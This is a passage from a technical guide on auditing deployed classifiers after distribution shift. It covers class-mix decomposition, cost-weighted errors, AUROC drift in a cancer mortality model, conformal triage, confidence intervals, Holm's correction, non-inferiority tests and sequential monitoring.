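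Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, which companies regularly adjust through further training (fine-tuning). The revised paper partly supports this distinction. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version about four. Without that instruction, accuracy was 59.6 per cent in March and 51.0 per cent in June, a gap of 9 points instead of 33. Much of the decline therefore came from the June version not following the instruction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such a change is still a problem for someone whose prompt has stopped working.

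The set-up is the reverse of a before-and-after audit, because here the model changed and the questions did not. The arithmetic is the same. With fixed questions the mix effect is zero, so the whole change is a recall effect, weighted by the shares that the researchers chose. On the balanced set it is

$$0.5 \times (-95.2) + 0.5 \times (+29.4) = -32.9 \text{ points}$$

With primes only, the weights are 1 and 0, and the change is −95.2 points. Neither mix resembles what a user would get by picking numbers at random, since only about 11 per cent of the numbers in this range are prime. The last row of the table applies this 11 per cent mix to the recalls worked out above.

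| Questions | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half random composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Random numbers, 11% of them prime | about 73% | about 89% |

The June version would be more accurate on random numbers, although it can hardly recognise a prime. It would remain more accurate as long as fewer than about 24 per cent of the numbers tested were prime.

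### Macro averages

Macro-averaged recall avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on the class mix. With two classes, a model that always returns the same answer scores exactly 50 per cent.

However, the macro average is noisier than overall accuracy. A third of the insurer's macro average depends on 100 frauds. At the pre-shift recalls, its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is about 1.7 points, compared with 0.7 for overall accuracy. Rarer classes make the noise worse. If the insurer counted legal threats as a fourth class and the sample contained two of them, one extra miss would lower the macro average by 12.5 points.

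A macro average can also hide a failing class. If fraud recall fell from 70 to 50 per cent while urgent recall rose from 80 to 92 and routine recall from 90 to 98, the macro average would stay at 80 per cent. Equal weights are appropriate only if a lost point of recall matters equally in every class, and the insurer has no reason to believe it does.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

If the insurer can say what each kind of mistake costs, the auditor can calculate the average cost per message. Let *w<sub>kl</sub>* be the cost of assigning a message of class *k* to class *l*. With *π<sub>k</sub>* and *c<sub>kl</sub>* as before, the average cost is

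$$C = \sum_k \pi_k \sum_{l \neq k} w_{kl}\,c_{kl}$$

When every cost is 1, this is the ordinary error rate. The costs below are invented, and the counts come from the insurer's confusion matrices.

| Mistake | Cost | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud taken for routine | £500 | 20 | 56 |
| Fraud taken for urgent | £50 | 10 | 8 |
| Urgent taken for routine | £40 | 50 | 42 |
| Urgent taken for fraud | £10 | 10 | 8 |
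| Routine taken for fraud | £10 | 40 | 26 |
| Routine taken for urgent | £5 | 120 | 110 |
| Average cost per message | | £6.80 | £15.49 |

The number of mistakes is still 250 in each sample, but the average cost has more than doubled.

Nobody knows the true cost of a missed fraud, but the auditor often doesn't need it. If the other costs in the table are right, the total rises whenever mistaking a fraud for a routine claim costs more than £17.50. An insurer that is sure the cost is above £17.50 can accept the conclusion without agreeing that it is £500. When the result depends on a disputed cost, the insurer should settle the figure before seeing the errors, for the same reason that it fixes the tolerance in advance.

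Average cost also changes with the class mix, so it needs the same split as accuracy. With the average cost per message in each class in place of recall, the new mix lowered the overall average by about £0.37 per message, and the new error rates raised it by about £9.05.

In medicine, where a missed case may mean an avoidable death, it is harder to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error. Medical researchers tend to report measures that don't require this decision, especially the area under the ROC curve.

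### AUROC and a cancer model in the pandemic

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) depends only on how a model ranks cases. Suppose a hospital flags every patient whose predicted risk of death is at least 10 per cent. Four patients who will die have scores of 30, 18, 14 and 8 per cent, and four who will survive have scores of 12, 6, 4 and 2. The hospital flags three of the four who will die. There are 16 ways to pair a patient who will die with one who will survive, and the patient who will die has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94.

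Now suppose that every score drops by a third. The ranking is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.94, but the patient who scored 14 per cent now scores about 9. The hospital no longer flags them, and recall falls from 75 to 50 per cent. Overall accuracy stays at six of the eight patients, because the survivor who scored 12 per cent also drops below the threshold, which removes a false alarm.

A model at the University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics had a similar problem during the pandemic. It uses the previous six months of records to predict whether an outpatient will die within 180 days. When the risk is above 10 per cent, the system prompts the clinician to talk with the patient about serious illness and future care. An earlier validation had found an AUROC of 0.89. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues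 (2022) examined the model's scores for 237,336 appointments in 2019 and 2020. They treated March to May 2020 as a transition and compared the months before it with the months after.

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for patients who died within 180 days | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Appointments flagged as high risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk | 13.2% | 11.0% |
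| Observed 180-day mortality | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Appointments with no preceding laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |

The 95 per cent intervals for recall were 55.8 to 61.9 before the shift and 36.8 to 47.8 after, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The model went from missing about 41 of every 100 patients who died to missing about 58. Yet the journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. AUROC measures discrimination, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have had little reason to investigate.

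Parikh and colleagues suspect that the lack of laboratory tests contributed to the fall in predicted risk. Patients without recent tests had an average predicted risk of 1.5 per cent in both periods. For those with tests, the average was about 16 per cent before the pandemic and 14 per cent later. Kitagawa's split attributes about 0.9 points of the fall to the larger share of untested patients and about 1.6 points to lower scores among those with tests. The sum slightly exceeds the reported fall of 2.2 points because the published averages are rounded. Missing tests therefore seem to explain a good part of the fall, but less than half.

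Some of the fall in scores may have been correct. Flagged appointments became 19 per cent less common, but mortality also fell by 14 per cent, so a good model would have flagged somewhat fewer people. Lower mortality does not by itself explain the drop in recall, which is calculated only from patients who died.

The comparison of recall also has a weakness. The researchers included only patients who appeared in just one of the two periods, and used each patient's first appointment in that period. The later group therefore excluded anyone the clinics had seen in the 14 months before the pandemic, while the earlier group could include people who had been patients for years. New patients may have less in their records and so get lower scores, regardless of the pandemic. When the researchers used a random appointment for each patient instead of the first, recall was higher in both periods and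 fell by 12 points (from 71.5 to 59.8 per cent) rather than 16.5.

AUROC can also hide a loss of precision when the positive class is rare. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports on models that predict death in hospital after surgery, which happens to about 1 per cent of patients. During the pandemic, the trade-off between precision and recall became drastically worse while AUROC barely changed, at least for one type of model. With 99 survivors for every death, wrongly flagging one more survivor in 100 adds about one false alarm per death, which lowers precision a lot but barely changes the ranking of patients. The satellite model that detects internal waves showed the same pattern.

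In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Parikh said that statistics such as AUROC don't necessarily reflect the effect on patients, and that hospitals should track how a model's output changes decisions and for whom. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, measures recall, the false-positive rate, precision, negative predictive value, F1 and accuracy. All six depend on the threshold, so they can change even when the ranking stays the same. Accuracy still may not reveal a general drop in scores, as with the eight patients, but recall falls whenever the score of a patient who will die drops below the threshold.

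### Pooled and class-wise correction in lung cancer

Models that express their uncertainty have their own overall measure, which can hide a failing class in the same way. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took models trained on one group of lung-cancer patients to predict death within two years and ran them, unchanged, on 123 patients from a second group with a lower death rate. Of the 123 patients, 28 died.

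A triage rule turns each score into a set of possible outcomes, which can contain "survives", "dies", both or neither. The system releases a patient without human review if the set contains only "survives", and sends everyone else to a clinician.

The researchers build these sets by split conformal prediction. For each of 31 patients with known outcomes, they calculate one minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. They choose a cutoff that about 90 per cent of these values fall below. For a new patient, they calculate the same value for each possible outcome and include the outcome in the set if its value is at or below the cutoff. As long as new patients resemble the 31, the set will contain the true outcome for at least 90 per cent of patients. This percentage, called the marginal coverage, is an average over classes weighted by the class mix, like overall accuracy.

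Because fewer patients died in the second group, the researchers also tried correcting the scores first. They shifted every patient's log-odds of death by the same amount, chosen so that the average predicted risk matched the death rate among another 31 patients. They evaluated the result on the remaining 61 and repeated the procedure for 200 random splits. For the model based on clinical records, the averages were:

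| Rule | Patients sent to review | Deaths released without review |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, no correction | 100% | 0% |
| One cutoff, corrected scores | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate cutoff for each class | 95.6% | 1.7% |

With a single cutoff, the correction cut the number of reviews by more than half, but coverage for the patients who died fell from 100 to 61 per cent. The correction still seemed to work very well overall because marginal coverage barely moved, from 91.7 to 91.0 per cent. Since 22.8 per cent of patients died, coverage for the survivors must have risen from about 89 per cent to nearly 100, which offset most of the drop.

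Li and colleagues derive how low coverage for the deaths could go. If survivors had perfect coverage and deaths had coverage *C*, an overall figure of at least 90 per cent would require only

$$0.228\,C + 0.772 \geq 0.90, \qquad C \geq 0.561$$

So the promise of 90 per cent overall is compatible with failing 44 per cent of the patients who die.

A separate cutoff for each class fixes this in principle, but it needs enough deaths in the calibration group. For a class with *n* calibration cases, the method sorts their values in ascending order and takes the one at position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up. With eight deaths that would be the ninth value, which doesn't exist, so the rule includes "dies" in every set and releases nobody. The 31 calibration patients included about seven deaths on average, and in a larger run of 1,000 splits, 77 per cent of the splits had eight or fewer. Increasing the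 calibration group to 61 patients nearly eliminated this problem, but the rule still sent 85 per cent of patients to review and released 6.6 per cent of the patients who died.

With only 28 deaths in total, these figures are rough. The 39 per cent had a standard deviation of 21.5 points across the splits, which all reuse the same patients. A second model, based on features of the patients' scans, released about 41 per cent of the deaths with or without the correction, so the correction is not always the cause. The researchers describe their work as a study of the mechanism, not as clinical validation. An auditor should check the effect of any correction for a new class mix on each class separately, since the overall figure may look fine because the larger class has gained.

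### When overall accuracy is the right measure

Overall accuracy is the right measure when all mistakes are about equally serious and the aim is to predict how many there will be. For example, a parcel company might use a model to read handwritten postcodes. A misread digit sends the parcel to the wrong depot, and the cost of sending it on hardly depends on which digit was misread. If the company starts to serve a region whose postcodes contain more of the digits the model often misreads, overall accuracy will fall even if the model reads each digit as well as before. The company will then send a larger share of its parcels to the wrong depot, but a macro average, which gives every digit equal weight, would not show this.

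Overall accuracy can also be a good basis for one decision but not another. The insurer needs staff to correct misrouted messages, and if each correction takes about the same time, an unchanged accuracy of 87.5 per cent means it needs as many staff as before. The same figure would be a poor basis for deciding whether to keep answering the routine queue automatically.

In either case the sample must have the same class mix as the real cases, so it must be random or correctly weighted. To forecast accuracy, the auditor should weight the latest recalls by the class mix expected in future. If the insurer expects fraud to double to 10 per cent of messages and routine messages to fall to 80 per cent, the post-shift recalls give an accuracy of 84.7 per cent, nearly three points lower, even if the model handles each class as it does now.

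## Separating real changes from chance

The insurer's recall fell by 34 points for fraud and by 5 points for urgent messages. A different random draw of messages would have given somewhat different figures, so before looking for causes, the auditor has to work out how much recall could change because of the draw alone.

### An interval for the change in recall

Let *r*<sub>0</sub> be the recall of a class before the shift, measured on *n*<sub>0</sub> cases, and *r*<sub>1</sub> the recall after it, measured on *n*<sub>1</sub> cases. The change is *d* = *r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>0</sub>, and an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for it is

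$$d \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n_0}+\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1}}$$

The auditor calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change from the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of the difference's estimated variance. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with fresh samples, about 95 per cent of these intervals would contain the true change.

Each *n* is the number of cases in the class being measured. The insurer's 1,900 other messages don't affect fraud recall. With 100 frauds in each sample, the margin is 13 points. An auditor who wrongly used 2,000 in the formula would get a margin of 3 points.

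| Class | Cases before, after | Change in recall (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,600, 1,700 | +2 | 0 to +4 | 0.045 |
| Urgent | 300, 200 | −5 | −12.5 to +2.5 | 0.19 |
| Fraud | 100, 100 | −34 | −47 to −21 | below 0.000001 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large, in either direction, if the true recall had stayed the same. Chance can't plausibly explain the drop in fraud recall, but it could easily explain the drop for urgent messages. The intervals cover only random sampling variation. The real uncertainty is larger because labelling differences and ordinary variation between quarters also affect the results.

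### Testing several classes

The routine gain just passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but the auditor tested three classes. If no recall had changed, each test would still have a 5 per cent chance of a false finding, and three independent tests would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one. With 42 independent tests, one for each tunnel stretch in the silver mine study, the chance would be 88 per cent.

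The classical remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result, here 0.0167. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) improved on it. Holm's rule puts the p-values in ascending order and compares the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For the insurer, the fraud p-value is far below 0.0167, so the loss on fraud is significant. The routine p-value, 0.045, is above 0.025, so the procedure stops there and the gain on routine messages isn't significant.

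The later thresholds are looser, but the chance of any false finding is still at most 5 per cent. Suppose *m* of the classes haven't changed. The chance that at least one of their p-values is below 0.05/*m* is at most *m* × 0.05/*m*, which is 0.05. If none is that small, the rule can't make a false finding. When it reaches the first unchanged class, at least *m* classes remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*m*.

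Holm's rule finds everything that Bonferroni finds and sometimes more. Holm gives an example with ten tests, in which four effects are absent, four are very large and two are moderate. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44 per cent of the time and Holm's rule 57 per cent. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suggest that researchers may have neglected the rule because its usual form shows only whether each result is significant, so they restate it using adjusted p-values. The auditor multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. The routine gain then has an adjusted p-value of 0.09.

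The improvement applies only to tests, and Holm notes that the rule can't produce narrower confidence intervals than Bonferroni does. For all three intervals to be right together 95 per cent of the time, the multiplier must rise from 1.96 to 2.39. The fraud interval then widens to −50 to −18 points, and the routine interval now includes zero.

The auditor should list the tests in advance and leave out hopeless ones. Adding a class with two cases would lower the first threshold from 0.0167 to 0.0125 with no real prospect of finding anything. (Searching through many subgroups makes the problem of multiple tests much worse.)

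### When a class has only a few cases

Suppose each sample had contained ten frauds, and the model had caught 7 before the shift and 4 after it. The formula would give an interval of −72 to +12 points, so the auditor couldn't rule out either a large drop or a modest improvement.

The formula is also unreliable with only ten frauds per sample. It assumes that recall follows a smooth bell curve, but with ten cases recall can take only eleven values. It also estimates the standard error from the observed recall. If the model catches all ten frauds in both samples, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval for the change in recall runs from 0 to 0, which wrongly rules out any change.

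Agresti and Caffo (2000), in *Simple and Effective Confidence Intervals for Proportions and Differences of Proportions*, calculated how often confidence intervals for the difference between two proportions contain the true difference, across a wide range of true proportions. With ten cases per sample, the simple formula's 95 per cent interval contained it less than 93 per cent of the time in 88 per cent of the settings. Adding one success and one failure to each sample before applying the same formula, so that 7 of 10 becomes 8 of 12, reduced that 88 per cent to 1 per cent.

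An alternative is Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which starts from a better interval for each recall separately (the Wilson interval) and combines the two. If *l*<sub>0</sub> and *u*<sub>0</sub> are the Wilson limits before the shift and *l*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> the limits after it, the interval for the change runs from

$$d-\sqrt{(r_1-l_1)^2+(u_0-r_0)^2}\quad\text{to}\quad d+\sqrt{(u_1-r_1)^2+(r_0-l_0)^2}$$

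| Frauds caught before, after | Simple formula | Agresti–Caffo | Newcombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10, 4 of 10 | −72 to +12 | −64 to +14 | −60 to +12 |
| 10 of 10, 7 of 10 | −58 to −2 | −56 to +6 | −60 to +4 |
| 10 of 10, 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | −22 to +22 | −28 to +28 |

In the second row, only the simple formula would lead the auditor to report a significant drop. In the first row, that formula gives the widest interval of the three, so narrow intervals aren't its only problem. Agresti and Caffo attribute the problem to centring the interval exactly on the observed difference. Their own interval tends to be a little too wide when both recalls are close to 0 or 100 per cent, and Newcombe's tends to be less so.

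Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, make a similar case against using the simple formula for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulations with 100 questions and a single model, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which treats every recall from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at first, then updates on the data. If a model caught 7 of ten frauds before the shift and 4 of ten after, this gives a 90 per cent probability that recall fell. An auditor may find that probability easier to use than an interval that includes zero, but it depends on the starting assumption, especially when there are few cases.

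The same approach works for F1, which doesn't fit the formula above because it isn't a simple average of right and wrong answers. Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts in a two-class confusion matrix and use the result to draw thousands of plausible sets of cell probabilities. They calculate F1 for each set and take the middle 95 per cent of the values. An auditor can draw F1 values this way for both the before and after samples and subtract one set of values from the other.

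### How many cases an audit needs

The auditor can calculate the necessary sample size before paying for labels. Suppose the insurer wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant change (80 per cent power) if recall for a class really falls from 80 to 70 per cent. The number of cases of that class needed in each sample is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[r_0(1-r_0)+r_1(1-r_1)]}{(r_0-r_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.16+0.21)}{0.01}\approx 290$$

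The 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent interval and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. To get the size of a random sample, the auditor divides the number of cases needed from the class by the class's share of all cases, as *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* does for medical tests.

| Fall in recall | Cases of the class per sample | Random sample if the class is 5% of cases | Random sample if it is 0.1% |
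|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 21,800 | 1,090,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 5,800 | 290,000 |
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 1,600 | 80,000 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes a sample roughly four times as large. With 100 frauds in each sample, the insurer had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 70 per cent only if the drop was about 19 points or more. For the Melbourne self-harm classifier, cases make up 1.4 per cent of notes, so finding 290 of them means labelling about 20,700 notes per sample. At up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 notes, each sample takes up to about 410 person-hours to label.

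For a rare class, then, a random sample of practical size will usually reveal only a very large failure. Old labelled cases help if the operator has kept them. With 1,000 old cases of the class, detecting the fall in recall from 80 to 70 per cent takes about 190 new ones instead of 290. More old cases can't bring the number of new ones below about 165, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the new recall.

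Sampling by predicted class also finds more frauds, but the formula does not apply to the weighted estimate. In the earlier example with 500 flagged and 500 unflagged cases, putting all 305 labelled frauds into the formula gives a margin of 6 points for the weighted recall of 55 per cent. The true margin is about 22 points, because the five missed frauds are weighted so heavily. The 305 frauds give about as much precision as 20 drawn at random. The auditor can get a valid interval by repeatedly resampling the labelled cases, separately within the flagged and unflagged groups, and recalculating the weighted recall each time.

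### Several cases from one person

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. If one patient visits ten times and always describes an injury in words the model misreads, the ten errors provide little more evidence than one would.

Suppose the insurer's 100 frauds in each sample came from 20 fraudsters who sent five messages each. If every person contributes *m* cases and the correlation between the model's successes on two cases from the same person is ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of

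$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the interval is √3, or 1.73, times as wide. The fraud interval grows from −47 to −21 points to −57 to −11. The drop is still significant, but a 15-point drop would no longer be. The correction can be much larger in practice. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that standard errors which allow for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times the naive ones.

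The auditor rarely knows ρ, but can resample whole people instead of single cases:

1. From the people with at least one fraud in the pre-shift sample, draw the same number at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all of each person's frauds.
2. Do the same with the post-shift sample.
3. Calculate the change in recall between the two resampled sets.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

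If some people appear in both samples, the two recalls are not independent, so the auditor should draw people from the combined list and take each person's cases from both periods together. The unit drawn should be the largest group whose errors are likely to be correlated. For example, if twenty patients share a triage nurse with unusual spelling, the unit may be the nurse.

Resampling doesn't help much when there are few people to resample. Bowyer and colleagues found that both ordinary resampling and a formula designed for clustered questions gave intervals too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate worked at every sample size. A simpler option is to keep one case per person, as the cancer clinic researchers did with appointments, but that discards data, and the choice of case can change the result.

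### McNemar's test and two models on the same cases

Many software packages offer McNemar's test for comparing classifiers, and auditors sometimes apply it to a distribution shift by mistake. It is designed for two models that have judged the same cases. Suppose the insurer retrains its model and runs the old and new versions on the 100 post-shift frauds. Both catch 33, only the old version catches 3, only the new version catches 13, and both miss 51. The 84 frauds on which they agree don't help to show which version is better. McNemar's test compares the other two counts:

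$$\frac{(13-3)^2}{13+3}=6.25$$

The improvement from 36 to 46 per cent has a p-value of 0.012, so it is significant. The formula for separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.15, because it doesn't account for both versions being tested on the same easy and hard messages.

A before-and-after audit has one model and two sets of messages. No message from March corresponds to a particular message from September, so the four counts are undefined. An auditor could pair the first fraud in one file with the first in the other, and so on, but shuffling either file would change the counts and the p-value. Pairing makes sense only when the same item occurs under both conditions, for instance when a hospital scans the same patients with its old and new machines.

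### No significant change is not evidence of safety

Recall for urgent messages fell by five points. The change was not significant, but the interval runs down to −12.5 points, so the result does not show that the model still works for urgent messages. If lack of significance counted as a pass, the auditor could make a model pass by collecting less data. With 20 urgent messages in each sample instead of 300 and 200, even a drop of 20 points would not have been significant.

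To show that any loss is acceptably small, the auditor reverses the burden of proof. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it when a new drug has some other advantage and only needs to be not much worse than the old one. Let δ be the tolerance. The starting hypothesis is that recall has fallen by δ or more, and the auditor rejects it if

$$\frac{d+\delta}{\text{standard error of } d}>1.96$$

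This is the same as requiring the lower limit of the 95 per cent interval to be above −δ. If true recall has fallen by the full tolerance, the class will still wrongly pass the test about 2.5 per cent of the time.

With a tolerance of five points, the insurer's classes come out as follows.

| Class | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 to +4 | any loss is smaller than the tolerance |
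| Urgent | −12.5 to +2.5 | undecided |
| Fraud | −47 to −21 | the loss exceeds the tolerance |

A change can also be statistically significant but still acceptable. If the insurer had 16,000 routine messages in each sample and recall fell from 90 to 89 per cent, the interval for the change would be −1.7 to −0.3 points. Recall would almost certainly have fallen, but by much less than five points.

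Showing that any loss is small takes more data than many auditors expect. If recall is 80 per cent both before and after the shift, an audit that must rule out a fall of five points or more needs about 1,000 cases of the class in each sample to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the true fall is two points, only three points of tolerance remain, and the requirement rises to about 2,900 cases per sample.

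Whether testing several classes requires a correction depends on the claim. If the auditor approves the model only when every class passes, no correction is needed, because a wrong approval can happen only if a class that has worsened too much passes its own test. Certifying classes one by one requires Holm's rule, because each extra test adds another chance of a wrong certificate.

The choice of interval can decide a borderline case. Bai, Komorowski and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods*, recalculated the results of 213 antibiotic trials with five types of interval. All five led to the same conclusion in 97.7 per cent of the 216 comparisons with a stated tolerance. The intervals differed more in small trials with high success rates. In 18 comparisons with at most 100 patients in the smaller group and success rates above 90 per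 cent, 17 showed non-inferiority with the simple formula and 14 with Newcombe's interval. A model with 97 per cent recall on a class of 60 cases has a similarly small sample and high success rate, so the auditor should choose the interval along with the tolerance. About 60 per cent of the comparisons came from papers that didn't specify the type of interval used.

### Checking again as new labels arrive

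Labels often arrive week by week after a shift, and repeating the test as they arrive raises the chance of a false alarm, because a 95 per cent interval is meant for one look at a sample of planned size. If the auditor tests at the 5 per cent level after each tenth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19 per cent. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is almost certain.

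Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that allows a look after every case. It compares two bounds. *U* is an upper confidence bound on the old error rate, calculated once from the pre-shift sample. *L<sub>t</sub>* is a lower confidence bound on the new error rate after *t* cases. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as

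$$L_t > U+\delta$$

*L<sub>t</sub>* must be time-uniform, meaning that it stays below the true error rate at every *t* at once with, say, 97.5 per cent probability. If *U* also has a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, because a false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to fail.

A basic version for the insurer's frauds shows how this works. The model missed 30 of 100 frauds before the shift. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any losses between 0 and 1, gives

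$$U=0.30+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.025)}{2\times 100}}=0.436$$

With a tolerance of five points, the alarm threshold is 48.6 per cent. For the lower bound, the auditor divides the remaining 2.5 per cent among all future looks, giving look *t* a share of 6/(π²*t*²), since these shares add up to one. If *m<sub>t</sub>* is the share of frauds missed so far,

$$L_t=m_t-\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(\pi^2t^2/0.15\right)}{2t}}$$

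Suppose the model keeps missing 64 per cent of new frauds. After 100 frauds, *L<sub>t</sub>* is only 38 per cent, and the alarm comes after about 330. A single planned test on 100 frauds had already shown a drop of more than five points, so being able to check at any time delays detection. Much of the delay comes from the small pre-shift sample. With 1,000 old frauds, the alarm would come after about 110 new ones.

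Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that adapt to how variable the losses are, so the alarm triggers earlier without more false alarms. They tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits, using distorted images and a tolerance of ten points. Only moving the digit within the frame consistently triggered the alarm, although this is arguably the most harmless of the distortions to a human reader.

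The method needs true labels, but they can arrive late and in batches. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues replace the labels with a second model that flags likely errors. Their guarantee requires that false flags become no more common after the shift, and they don't claim that this condition always holds exactly.

*L<sub>t</sub>* applies to the average error rate since monitoring began, so if the rate drifts, a long good period can hide a recent failure. Suppose the monitor had already seen 1,000 frauds at the old miss rate of 30 per cent when the rate jumped to 64 per cent. Even with no sampling error, the average would pass 35 per cent only after another 172 frauds. When the date of the shift is known, the auditor should start the monitor on that date.

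When the start of the shift isn't known, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee is then weaker. With a false-alarm level of 5 per cent per test, false alarms are guaranteed only to come at least 20 cases apart on average. An insurer that can tolerate one false alarm per 10,000 frauds would have to set the level at 0.01 per cent, and would wait longer for a true alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method that the expected delay is longer when the increase in the error rate is smaller, so a monitor may take a long time to detect an increase only slightly above the tolerance. The absence of an alarm therefore isn't evidence that the model is within the tolerance, and the auditor still needs a non-inferiority test to show that it is.

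## Attributing the change to new inputs or to a changed relationship

The insurer knows that its model misses far more frauds than before and that chance can't explain the increase. Its next step depends on the cause. If fraudsters always sent a few short, vague messages that the model handled badly and now send many more, engineers can retrain the model with more weight on the examples of such messages already in the training data. If the new frauds instead mention a payment service that launched last month, the training data contain no examples to reweight, and someone has to label messages about that service.

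Alternatively, the messages may look the same as before, but a phrase that used to come from honest customers now usually comes from fraudsters. Giving old examples more weight would then make the model worse, because it would learn the old answer from their labels. The insurer needs either new labels for familiar messages or an extra input that distinguishes the two groups, such as the age of the customer's account.

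An increase in vague messages or a new topic is covariate shift, while a familiar phrase that now signals fraud is concept shift. Both can happen at once, so the auditor wants to know how much of the extra error each causes.

### The two-term split

Let *R<sub>P</sub>*(*x*) be the model's average loss on pre-shift cases with input *x*, and *R<sub>Q</sub>*(*x*) its average loss on post-shift cases with the same input. Write *P<sub>X</sub>* and *Q<sub>X</sub>* for the distributions of inputs alone. Then

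$$\Delta = \left\{E_{Q_X}[R_P(X)] - E_{P_X}[R_P(X)]\right\} + E_{Q_X}[R_Q(X) - R_P(X)]$$

The part in braces is the effect of new inputs under the old relationship, and the rest is the effect of the new relationship. This is Kitagawa's problem with inputs in place of classes.

Take a model that receives only two types of input, *a* and *b*, and sees nothing but the type.

| Input type | Share before | Share after | Error before | Error after |
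|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 80% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| *b* | 20% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| All inputs | | | 14% | 28% |

The frozen model gives every *b* the same answer, so its error rate on *b* can rise only if a larger share of those inputs now have a label that differs from that answer. The relationship between inputs and labels has therefore changed, as has the mix of inputs. If only the mix had changed and the error rates had stayed the same, the total error would be 22 per cent. By this calculation, the change in inputs accounts for 8 of the 14 extra percentage points and the changed relationship for 6.

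The auditor could just as well change the relationship first. With the old shares and the new error rates, the total would be 16 per cent, which attributes 2 points of the change to the relationship and 12 to the inputs. The results differ because the first calculation applies the ten-point rise in the error rate on *b* to 60 per cent of inputs, and the second applies it to 20 per cent.

In practice, auditors often take the order from a fixed procedure without discussing the choice. For example, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a procedure for credit-scoring models in which the validator first tests whether a new composition of borrowers explains the loss, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to degradation of the model. In the example, changing the inputs first gives the relationship its largest possible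 share. The remainder also includes anything the earlier steps missed, such as a change in labelling.

The inputs-first version also requires *R<sub>P</sub>* for every new input, but nobody has measured the old error rate on a type *c* that appears only after the shift.

### DISDE step by step

Cai and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing the two relationships only on inputs that are common in both periods. They call their method DIstribution Shift DEcomposition, or DISDE. It uses an artificial "shared" distribution of inputs, *S*, whose density is

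$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

where *p* and *q* are the densities of the old and new inputs. An input that is rare in either period has little weight in *S*, and one that is missing from either has none. The change in loss then splits into three differences:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs: old to shared}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{relationship}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs: shared to new}}$$

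With real data, the auditor can't work out *p* and *q* for every possible input, so they train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to estimate the probability π(*x*) that a case with input *x* is new. If the samples are the same size, π(*x*) equals *q*/(*p* + *q*). Weighting each old case by π(*x*) therefore turns the old sample into a sample from *S*, and weighting each new case by 1 − π(*x*) does the same for the new sample. With 1,000 cases from each period of the example, the procedure runs as follows.

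1. Measure the model's error rate on each sample. This gives 14 and 28 per cent.
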